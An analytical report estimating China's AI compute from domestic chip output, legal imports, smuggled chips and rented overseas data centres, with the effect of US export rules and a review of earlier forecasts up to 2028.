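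China is further along with older DUV machines. It began producing its own immersion DUV scanners in 2026, according to *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026). Immersion machines print through a thin layer of water to get finer lines, and SMIC needs them for its 7 nm chips. But Chinese makers are aiming for only five DUV machines a year, while ASML makes 130, according to James.

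Most of China's DUV machines are imports. Chinese factories have at least 340, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. The Dutch government barred sales of ASML's best DUV models in 2023, but ASML can still sell older ones, including the NXT:1980, which Patel and colleagues consider perfectly capable of 7 nm-class work.

The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would stop most of the remaining sales. It would give allied governments eight months to adopt matching rules, then direct the administration to apply American rules to those countries' companies. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government has formally rejected the act, citing sovereignty and the risk to ASML. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed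 to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century.

Negotiators softened one provision, which originally would have banned ASML's staff from servicing restricted machines already in China. The new text requires them to get American permission. Servicing may matter more than sales in the short run, because a scanner that nobody maintains gradually stops producing good wafers. A lithography specialist quoted in Hindustan Times warned that a ban would probably hand the machines to a Chinese company, which could take them apart and hire ASML's local staff.

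The bill would also have drawbacks outside AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and household electronics. It could not expand that production without new DUV machines. ASML earned 19% of its revenue in China in the first nine months of 2026, and those sales help pay for its research.

The MATCH Act would have little effect on a forecast for 2028. If CXMT's HBM capacity stopped growing at the end of 2027, the five-month delay would limit Huawei's loss to about 13% of its Chinese HBM in 2028. CXMT could probably prevent even that loss by converting ordinary DRAM lines to HBM, which doesn't require new scanners. It would need tools to make the vertical connections and bond the layers, but it can still buy some of these from Japan.

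Epoch's figures imply that CXMT will be able to process about 420,000 DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2027. If its capacity stayed at that level and 30% went to HBM, CXMT would make about 126,000 HBM wafers a month, a fifth of the number in the optimistic case. Huawei's output in 2030 would then be about 3 million H100e instead of 12–18 million, unless Chinese toolmakers or stockpiled machines filled the gap.

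## Adding the foreign chips that China buys, smuggles or rents

Chinese chipmakers will produce between 1.1 and 1.8 million H100e in 2026. But in October the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that Chinese developers could use 4.6 million H100e of compute, according to ServerNews. Domestic chips from earlier years explain part of the difference, but most of it is American-designed hardware that Chinese companies bought legally, smuggled in, or rent abroad.

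Sellers' accounts record China's legal purchases of foreign chips. Estimates of smuggling start from indictments and news reports, and estimates of renting depend on identifying the tenants of foreign data centres.

### Legal purchases

Aqib Zakaria added up the legal purchases for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, using Epoch AI's sales data.

| Chip | When China could buy it | Chips | H100e |
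|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020–2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 2022–2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 2022–2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | Until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | Various | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Total | | about 1.97 million | about 460,000 |

The 90% confidence interval runs from 395,000 to 570,000 H100e, which is narrow for this subject. The H20 makes up three quarters of the chips but less than half of the compute, because it has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. It also has unusually fast memory, so it may serve users better than an H100 does, and the H100e total understates how useful these chips are for inference.

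Sales of the H20 stopped because of restrictions by both countries. The United States began to require a licence in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, after which China restricted imports. Sales of the H200 have followed a similar course. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, and so almost seven times as fast as the H20.

In December 2025, the American government announced that it would allow H200 sales to China. The next month, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Under the new policy, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the shipments of the same chip to American users, and the exports may not divert factory capacity that American customers need. The buyer must also screen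 its users, and the chips must go through independent testing in the United States. Because the cap depends on American purchases of the same chip, it leaves little room for more sales once American buyers have moved on to Blackwell and Rubin.

The cap has hardly mattered so far, because Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying the H200, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. ChinaTalk left the chip out of its April 2026 count because it could not confirm any orders.

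ByteDance and Alibaba still applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Beijing's import block would not apply. Those chips would have provided 2.4 times as much compute as all the chips China had ever bought legally. ChinaTalk reports that BIS returned all the applications without acting on them, as a House of Representatives disclosure revealed in November. The companies needed American permission even outside China because, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, the licence requirement has depended on where the buyer is headquartered since 2023.

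A forecast can therefore treat H200 sales as nearly all-or-nothing, because both governments have to allow them. China can still buy less powerful chips. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design graphics cards, which fall just under the export limits, to use for AI. If each were worth a quarter of an H100 (an invented figure), a million would add 250,000 H100e, more than all the H20s did.

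### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that a median of 660,000 H100e had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's compute at the time. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied more than legal imports and domestic production combined.

Epoch made two estimates of chip smuggling into China. Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and find a buyer in China, so counts at the two ends should roughly agree.

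The count of diverted chips starts from indictments and investigative reporting. Epoch listed every public allegation from 2024 and 2025, except those in which the attempt is known to have failed, and reached about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It then made two adjustments:

$$\text{smuggled compute} \approx \frac{\text{alleged diversions} \times \text{share that reached China}}{\text{share of smuggling that comes to light}}$$

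Two cases account for almost nine tenths of the allegations. In one, American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly alleges only that $510 million of it reached China, but other passages suggest that most of it did, and Epoch estimates between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. In the other case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 are worth about 111,000 H100e, and nobody has proved where they went.

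The second adjustment matters more. Epoch assumes that about 25% of smuggling is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The resulting median estimate is about 530,000 H100e, which implies that about 130,000 of the alleged total remained after Epoch's discounts. With the same 130,000, the total would be about 160,000 if investigators detect 80% of smuggling and 1.3 million if they detect 10%. The available cases are not enough to determine the true detection rate.

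Epoch's other count looks at the market inside China, where selling restricted chips is legal and vendors are therefore fairly easy to find. Following a method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Epoch multiplied the number of vendors by the chips each one sells. For 2024 it used 38 to 150 vendors, based on what journalists had found, and 204 to 12,000 chips a year for each. Taking the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale gives

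$$75 \times 1{,}560 \approx 118{,}000 \text{ chips.}$$

Epoch assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such vendors. This raises the total to about 144,000, close to CNAS's own estimate of 140,000 for that year. Over both years, Epoch's full simulation of the resale market gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The published figure of 660,000 comes from averaging random draws from the two distributions, with more weight on the diversion count. Epoch notes that this method favours a higher median and a narrower range. A simple average of the two medians would be 615,000, and giving more weight to diversion would lower it further. The two counts also share some cases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

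Other estimates are lower mainly because of the chips they assume smugglers chose.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch estimates that the average chip smuggled in 2025 was worth 1.7 H100e, while ChinaTalk estimates 1.4. Epoch's figure is higher because Epoch thinks about half of the chips were Blackwells. The Supermicro indictment and Financial Times reporting support the view that a large share were Blackwells.

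Trade records offer a check that does not depend on smugglers being caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. At the Supermicro case's rate of about 56,000 H100e per billion dollars, the $3.2 billion gap would equal about 180,000 H100e. Some of the servers may hold no restricted chips, and resale prices would lower the figure, but Malaysia is only one route. *Covert Compute*, Kondi's 2026 report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records to identify universities among the likely buyers of restricted chips. Records like these help confirm that the chips arrive but reveal little about the total.

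Smuggling may have been lower in 2026 than in 2025. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after Malaysia began to require export permits. If all smuggling fell that much, it would add about 100,000 H100e a year instead of 480,000. But smugglers could have switched to other routes, so a forecaster has little reason to choose a figure near either 100,000 or 480,000.

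### Renting compute abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could in practice rent Blackwell chips in Malaysia that they could not buy. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the 2023 rules barred exports "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly cover renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips.

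ChinaTalk and IFP give similar estimates of how much compute China rents. In November 2026, ChinaTalk estimated about 1.2 million H100e, roughly a fifth of the compute available to Chinese companies. IFP's October estimate was 1 million out of 4.6 million H100e, or 22%. In April, ChinaTalk had put the rented share at more than a third. Its estimate fell because it built a new model of China's total compute, not because the amount of rented compute shrank.

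Both estimates depend on identifying the tenants of a few data centres. ChinaTalk matched probable Chinese tenants to the data centres that Epoch AI tracks, and found that sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch tracks at locations with links to Chinese tenants. If ChinaTalk is wrong about the tenants of two of them, the tracked total would fall sharply. The total would also miss any Chinese tenants in smaller or less public data centres.

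The two sources differ more on growth. IFP expected rented compute to grow by 1.8 million H100e in a single year, to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that overseas leasing by China's largest cloud companies would double by 2029 to nearly 4 gigawatts, an increase of about 2 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt site holds about 0.9 million H100e of Blackwells or 2.27 million of Rubins. IFP's one-year increase would therefore take about 2 gigawatts if the new chips were Blackwells, as much as SemiAnalysis expected to be added through 2029, or about 0.8 gigawatts if they were Rubins.

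*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100e of AI chips were available to rent. It starts from the roughly 20 million H100e sold between 2022 and 2025 and subtracts the chips that went to China, to companies without a cloud business and to leading American labs. China's rented 1 to 1.2 million H100e would be about an eighth of the amount available.

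The delay in sending data between China and a foreign data centre should not matter much for training on rented chips. During training, chips exchange data mainly with each other inside the building, and the developer only has to get the training data there once. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives, for a model they planned to train on about 300 rented servers, according to 80,000 Hours. ChinaTalk argued in April that the delay probably ruled out large training runs, but it also published a reader's reply that the delay should not matter much and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

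By November, ChinaTalk had changed its view and estimated that rented clusters supply a third of the Chinese compute suitable for the most advanced models. It also cited an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that six leading models from four Chinese labs used Blackwell chips. The labs could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

### How much compute China has in total

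ChinaTalk's supply-side count in April 2026 was about 2.8 million H100e (90% confidence interval 1.8 to 4.8 million). Legal purchases contributed 460,000 and smuggled chips about 450,000, which leaves about 1.9 million for domestic production and renting. If renting was a little over a third of the total, as ChinaTalk estimated at the time, Chinese-made chips supplied slightly less than 1 million. Using Epoch's median for smuggled chips instead would raise the total to about 3 million.

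The next day, in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Nick Corvino estimated the same total from the number of chips that Chinese AI systems would need for the work they do. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other inference would keep 237,000 H100e running continuously. He assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000 H100e. Training needs about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If a training cluster runs for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each H100e provides about 2,336 hours, so training takes another 128,000 H100e. The sum is about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino treats as the least that China could have.

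To get from there to the whole stock, he assumed that only 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation:

$$\frac{558{,}000}{0.20} \approx 2.8 \text{ million H100e.}$$

The match with the supply-side count is striking, and the authors did not share their results until both had finished. But the total depends heavily on the 20% figure. It falls to 1.9 million at 30% and rises to 5.6 million at 10%, and Corvino took that 10–30% range from conversations and other people's estimates.

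The division also seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that sit idle in quiet hours and in the months between training runs. Averaged over the year, about 271,000 chips are running at once, 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training. Dividing 271,000 by 20% gives only 1.4 million, and reaching 2.8 million would require a utilisation of about 10%. The demand-side estimate is therefore compatible with the supply-side one but adds little support for it.

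China's official statistics are a better check. Without rented compute, ChinaTalk's April count is at most about 1.9 million H100e inside China. That falls between the industry ministry's totals, which convert to 1.6 million at the end of 2025 and 2.2 million in June 2026. The figures could still agree only because errors cancel out, since the ministry includes some weak older hardware and may miss smuggled chips.

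IFP's forecast of October 2026 has China's usable compute rising from 4.6 million H100e to 8.8 million in 2027. American-designed chips would make up about 65% of the later figure. Assuming that all the rented chips are American designs, the total divides as follows:

| Part of the 2027 forecast | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| American-designed, rented abroad | 2.8 |
| American-designed, inside China | 2.9 |
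| Chinese-designed | 3.1 |
| Total | 8.8 |

The figure for Chinese-designed chips looks reasonable. China's chipmakers had supplied nearly 1 million H100e by April 2026, and 20 more months at 1.1 to 1.8 million a year would bring their total to between 2.8 and 4 million.

IFP's figure of 2.9 million American-designed chips' worth of compute inside China is harder to explain. In April, ChinaTalk counted only about 0.9 million, including smuggled chips. Smuggling at its 2025 rate would add 0.8 million by the end of 2027, and graphics cards would add some more. Unless IFP starts from a much higher estimate of smuggling, the rest has to come from legal sales, which would require Beijing to let the H200 in. If Beijing doesn't, IFP's total could be 1 million too high even without any change in American rules.

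### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad that provides a significant amount of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese.

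"Significant" means more than 12 million in combined total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). With about 15,800 for an H100 and 36,000 for a B200, that is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H100s} \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{12{,}000{,}000}{36{,}000} \approx 330 \text{ B200s.}$$

Data centres that pool their computing count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by spreading a customer's work over several linked buildings. Training clusters for leading models use thousands of chips, so they are well above the limit.

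The rule also covers hardware that suppliers have already delivered. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator needs permission if it later lets Chinese customers use installed chips, including by renting them through an intermediary. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the licence requirement covers training a model for a Chinese company as well as renting it the chips. Suppliers have to ask who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

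BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because it does not see the same security threat in them. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

To reduce smuggling, BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for companies that already have approval.

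| Date | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 19 December 2026 | Shipments already on their way must arrive to qualify for the old rules |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing providers need a licence to go on serving Chinese customers |

Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the February date comes from guidance BIS issued on 1 December. The guidance did not relax the rule, and BIS will decide on each provider case by case.

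Another provision covers chips that Chinese companies design and have made abroad. BIS presumes that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless the factory or packaging firm can show otherwise. Factories could previously clear many of these chips themselves, without a licence. The new rule removes some of the ways they could do so when the designer is Chinese, and Holland & Knight notes that it also disrupts designers in other countries, including Israel. According to ChinaTalk, TSMC and Samsung began to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. Phone chips will probably get approval eventually. The effect on AI chips is unclear, partly because nobody knows how many Chinese designers had been using the options that the rule removes.

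### Doubts about enforcement

The rule has weaknesses in its legal basis, its wording and the department that has to apply it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it power over such services. It now says that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deals contestable, which gives operators an argument if the government tries to punish them for those deals.

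The exemption for recommender systems may be large. Chris McGuire warned that a broad reading could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, earns 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos. The same chips can train a language model, so BIS would have to verify how they were being used.

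The penalty for existing providers is also limited. Under the rule, those that continue without a licence after February "face future export restrictions". That is a much smaller threat to an operator whose building is already full of chips than to one that wants to expand.

It is unclear whether the Commerce Department wants to enforce the rule at all. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own regulation. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, recounts reports that Commerce had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its trade blacklist on 23 November, after the affair became public. So Commerce can act under pressure, but its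 enforcement record before then was poor.

### How much compute the rule removes

The share of renting that the rule stops depends on how much of it the rule covers, how many licences BIS grants, and how much leaks past:

$$\text{share stopped} = \text{share covered} \times (1 - \text{share licensed}) \times (1 - \text{share leaked})$$

ChinaTalk thinks the rule's legal scope covers nearly all the rented compute that ChinaTalk can identify. If the rule covers 95% of rented compute, licences allow 10% of that, and 10% of the rest leaks, the rule would stop 77% of renting. If a broad exemption for recommender systems cut coverage to 60%, and the licence and leak rates were both 40%, it would stop only 22%. Apart from the near-complete coverage, these inputs are illustrative. The table applies both cases to IFP's forecast for 2027. Its middle row assumes that existing rentals continue but do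 not grow.

| Enforcement | Rented compute (million H100e) | China's total (million H100e) | Cut in total | Effect on US lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 2.8 | 8.8 | – | – |
| Bad | 2.2 | 8.2 | 7% | × 1.07 |
| Growth stops, existing rentals stay | 1.0 | 7.0 | 20% | × 1.26 |
| Good | 0.6 | 6.6 | 24% | × 1.32 |

Stopping the growth achieves most of what good enforcement would, because IFP expected rented compute to nearly triple. It is also easier, since BIS can refuse licences for chips that have not yet left the factory, while removing customers from existing data centres requires the cooperation of foreign operators. The middle row is a sensible central case for a forecast, with a wide margin for weaker enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of renting that the rule stops would delay China's most advanced compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

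Rhodium Group expects a broader crackdown to have a larger effect. It projects that if the United States strictly enforced its controls on renting and smuggling and also withdrew the H200 licences, the American lead in 2027 would be 12 to 1 instead of 6 to 1. If American compute stayed the same, China's would have to halve, which would remove 4.4 million of IFP's 8.8 million H100e. Ending all renting would remove only 2.8 million, so the other 1.6 million would have to come from smuggled and legally imported chips. Rhodium considers a muddled path between strict enforcement and a deal with China more likely than either.

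Chinese companies would also look for replacements. Huawei could not supply many, because it is short of memory. But if Beijing dropped its objections and the United States approved the sale, 1.12 million H200s would make up for about half of what good enforcement removes. Smuggling would become more profitable, as it did when the United States restricted the H20 in 2025. Chinese companies that lose access to chips in Johor could also try renting them in the United States, as long as the rule leaves out data centres there.

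## Combining the estimates into a forecast

By early 2026, several groups had combined estimates of chip output, chip performance or foreign supply into forecasts of the compute gap. Comparing these forecasts with what has happened since shows which inputs are hardest to predict.

### The published forecasts

In 2025 the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* set out the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and expected those shares to hold through 2027. It assumed that China would keep smuggling chips as successfully as before while expanding its own production, and that the United States would keep enforcing its export controls poorly. It also treated TSMC as safely within the American sphere of influence, so the forecast has no case in which Taiwan's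 output stops.

The forecast's own inputs point to a falling Chinese share. It estimated that Chinese spending on AI chips in 2025 was about a quarter of American spending, and that sanctions had raised the cost of compute in China by about 60%. If Chinese companies also paid 60% more than American ones, American companies were adding 4 × 1.6 = 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese companies, which is more than the existing ratio of 5 to 1.

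*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, IFP, October 2025) estimated how much compute each country would obtain in 2026. If the United States banned all AI chip exports to China and nobody smuggled any, it would get 31 times as much compute as China. If it allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below 4. If it also allowed sales of comparable chips from other American companies, China could get 1.1 times as much as the United States. According to *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's 2026 testimony to a Senate committee, the same research put 2026 production at 6.89 million B300 equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei.

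McGuire's December 2025 forecast is the most detailed. It covers only Nvidia and Huawei, with two cases for Huawei. The median case follows the highest public estimates of Huawei's 2025 production, and the high case is double the median case throughout.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.125 million |
| Huawei chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
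| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Huawei models | 910C | Half 910C, half 950 | 950 |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, median case | Under 3% | About 2% | 1% |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

Huawei's 2% share for 2026 in the median case is half the high-case figure, and the other shares come from McGuire. Nvidia's chip count grows 50% a year, and each new Nvidia chip makes up 20% of production in its first year and 80% in its second. Huawei's share falls even though its chip count grows fivefold, because Nvidia's chips improve so much and the Ascend 950 has lower total processing performance than the 910C.

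McGuire also modelled exports of 3 million H200 chips to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 shipments would give China more compute than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Early in 2026, the researcher Erich Grunewald forecast how much compute China would acquire that year, excluding rentals. His central estimate was 320,000 B300 equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legal H200s to supply about 60% of the total and Chinese-made Ascends about 25%. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends made abroad for Huawei through proxies.

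| Forecast | Date | What it measures | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2025 | Shares of the world's advanced AI chips | Smuggling and weak enforcement continue, Taiwan stays safe | US 75%, China 15% through 2027 |
| Adamson and colleagues | October 2025 | Compute each country obtains in 2026 | No exports and no smuggling | US 31 times ahead |
| IFP, cited by Feith | October 2025 | American and Huawei output in 2026 | Not stated by Feith | Huawei at 1–2% of American output |
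| McGuire | December 2025 | Nvidia's and Huawei's annual output | Nvidia's chip count grows 50% a year | Huawei falls from 5% to 2% of Nvidia, high case |
| Grunewald | Early 2026 | China's acquisitions in 2026, without rentals | Legal H200 sales, HBM limits Huawei | 320,000 B300 equivalents |

### How the forecasts did

McGuire's high case got Huawei's share for 2026 almost exactly right, but it overestimated both companies' output. It treats 3 million H200s as about 9% of Nvidia's output, which implies a total of about 33 million H100e because an H200 is as fast as an H100.

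| 2026 output, million H100e | McGuire, high case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | about 33 | 23 |
| Huawei | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| Huawei as a share of Nvidia | 3.8% | 3.8% |

Both totals were about 45% too high, so the errors cancelled in the ratio between them. Epoch now estimates that Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, not the 6.75 million McGuire assumed, which explains about a third of Nvidia's excess. The rest comes from assuming too high a speed for the average chip. One likely reason is that McGuire measured speed by total processing performance, which gives higher scores to chips with fast 4-bit arithmetic.

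McGuire's figures for 2025 are also close to the sales data. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, shows Huawei shipping 132,000 H100e in the last quarter of 2025, 4.5% of Nvidia's 2.96 million. McGuire had estimated that Google's chips would provide 34% as much compute as Nvidia's in 2025, and in that quarter the figure was 33%.

The Huawei chip counts were less accurate. McGuire called 800,000 chips in 2025 an aggressive assumption because it was four times the US government's estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei made about that many, though some were the weaker 910B. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is halfway between McGuire's two cases.

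IFP's October 2025 estimates were too low for both countries. A B300 is worth 2.3 H100s by 8-bit speed and 3.4 by total processing performance, so IFP's American figure converts to 16 to 23 million H100e, but American designers will probably make about 34 million. IFP's range for Huawei converts to at most 0.54 million, well below the 0.88 million Epoch expects. The Huawei estimate was probably too low mainly because slower memory and smuggled HBM let the company make more chips than most forecasters expected.

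Grunewald's forecast was wrong about the H200. Feith told the Senate committee that China had received none as of April 2026. In December, Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reported that Beijing was still blocking them, although many were said to be in storage in Hong Kong. The forecast also underestimated Chinese production. It put production at a quarter of 320,000 B300 equivalents, or 0.18 to 0.27 million H100e, and Huawei alone will make more than three times that. China's total acquisitions will probably exceed Grunewald's central estimate even without the H200s.

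McGuire also misread Beijing. In December 2025, McGuire thought China was almost certainly refusing Nvidia's weaker H20 as a tactic to get better chips approved. The United States then approved a much better chip, and China blocked that too. Feith suggests that some officials may want Chinese labs to depend on Huawei, while others may be holding out for Blackwells or getting better chips by other routes.

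The AI Futures Project's estimate of 15% for China's share of the world's AI compute looks too high. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. That excludes smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 3% of the world total. Rented compute adds perhaps 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on whether Chinese companies were renting 0.5 or 1 million H100e. Including both smuggled and rented compute brings China's share to 11–13%.

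Assumptions about government policy were the least accurate, because the H200 needed approval from two governments and forecasters mostly watched one. Forecasts that assumed a single shortage would determine Huawei's output were also inaccurate, since Huawei found partial substitutes. Assumptions about Nvidia's chip count were more accurate because the company had told investors roughly how many chips it would make. The ratios were more accurate than the totals, but only because errors happened to cancel.

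### Inputs for a forecast to 2028

The forecast that follows is an original calculation from published estimates. No organisation named here has published these totals, and errors in the estimates carry over into them. It gives two measures:

- Annual output compares American-designed chips with Chinese-designed chips, wherever their owners install them.
- Installed base compares the compute inside the United States with all the compute that Chinese developers can use, including smuggled and rented chips.

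The second measure understates how much compute American companies own because it leaves out their data centres abroad, but it avoids counting rented chips for both countries.

All figures in this table are in millions of H100e, apart from the growth factor.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| American-designed output, 2026 | 29 | 34 | 40 |
| Its growth factor per year | 1.77 | 2.09 | 2.5 |
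| Chinese-designed output, 2026 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Chinese-designed output, 2028 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Chips smuggled into China each year | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Change in rented compute | Falls by 0.4 in 2027 | None | Grows by 1.8 a year |
| Compute that Chinese developers can use, end of 2026 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.0 |

**American output.** The low and high figures for 2026 are the limits calculated earlier from chip counts and memory shares. The middle case uses Voronoi's figures, in which Nvidia shipped 67.5% of the compute from the four big American designers at the end of 2025. At that share, Nvidia's 23 million H100e in 2026 implies a total of 34 million.

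The middle growth rate takes Nvidia from 23 million to 100 million H100e in 2028, as Epoch expects. The low rate takes it to 72 million, as would happen if memory makers expanded more slowly. The high rate is 2.5 times a year, the recent growth rate of new compute.

Unit shipments give a rough check on the middle rate. 聯合新聞網's *輝達霸權拉警報！2027年AI加速器市占恐剩33% Google急追* reports that DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, expects shipments of AI accelerators to grow by a factor of 1.65, from 15.8 million in 2026 to 26 million in 2027. For compute to grow by a factor of 2.09, the average chip would have to become 1.27 times as fast, which is easy to achieve in a year when Rubin replaces Blackwell. DIGITIMES expects Nvidia's share of those units to fall to 33% as Google and Amazon sell more of their own chips, so Nvidia's share of compute may fall below 67.5%.

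**Chinese output.** The range for 2026 depends on whether Huawei makes 80% or half of China's compute. For 2028, Epoch's estimate of Chinese HBM implies that the whole industry will make about 1.45 million H100e. The middle case adds 750,000 Ascend 960PRs, which have slower memory and are each worth about one H100. Huawei planned the same number of PR chips for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

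The low case halves the contribution of Chinese HBM. The high case starts from Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Huawei makes 12–18 million H100e. To get there, Huawei would have to double its output every year and make about 3.6 million H100e in 2028. Other Chinese designers would bring that year's total to about 5.4 million. In all cases, the 2027 figure is based on a constant growth rate between 2026 and 2028.

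The middle estimate of China's existing compute is IFP's 4.6 million H100e. The low estimate adds eight months of Chinese production to ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million for April 2026. The high estimate is 6 million, based on ChinaTalk's November estimate that 1.2 million rented H100e made up a fifth of China's compute.

Smuggling is one reason for the wide range. In *No Red Flags*, published by SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If that figure covers the power needs of a full site, the chips amount to 0.8 million H100e if they were all Hoppers and 1.4 million if they were all Blackwells. If it covers only the power that the chips themselves draw, those totals would be more than twice as high. IFP's estimate, a fifth of China's supply according to Hindustan Times, is about 0.9 million.

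One reason to take the high case seriously is DIGITIMES's estimate that China accounts for 15–25% of Nvidia's data-centre business once smuggling, rentals and Chinese-owned data centres abroad are included. The figure in Nvidia's accounts is 2.2%. Fifteen per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output would be about 3.5 million H100e in one year, which is hard to reconcile with a Chinese total of 4.6 million.

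**The American installed base.** Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that companies had sold 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025. The forecast gives the United States 75% of that total and of all later American-designed output, a share between Epoch's estimates of 72% since 2022 and 78% in early 2026. The forecast counts chips when companies buy them, but installation takes about three months, which is why Epoch thinks only 16 million of the 20 million were running.

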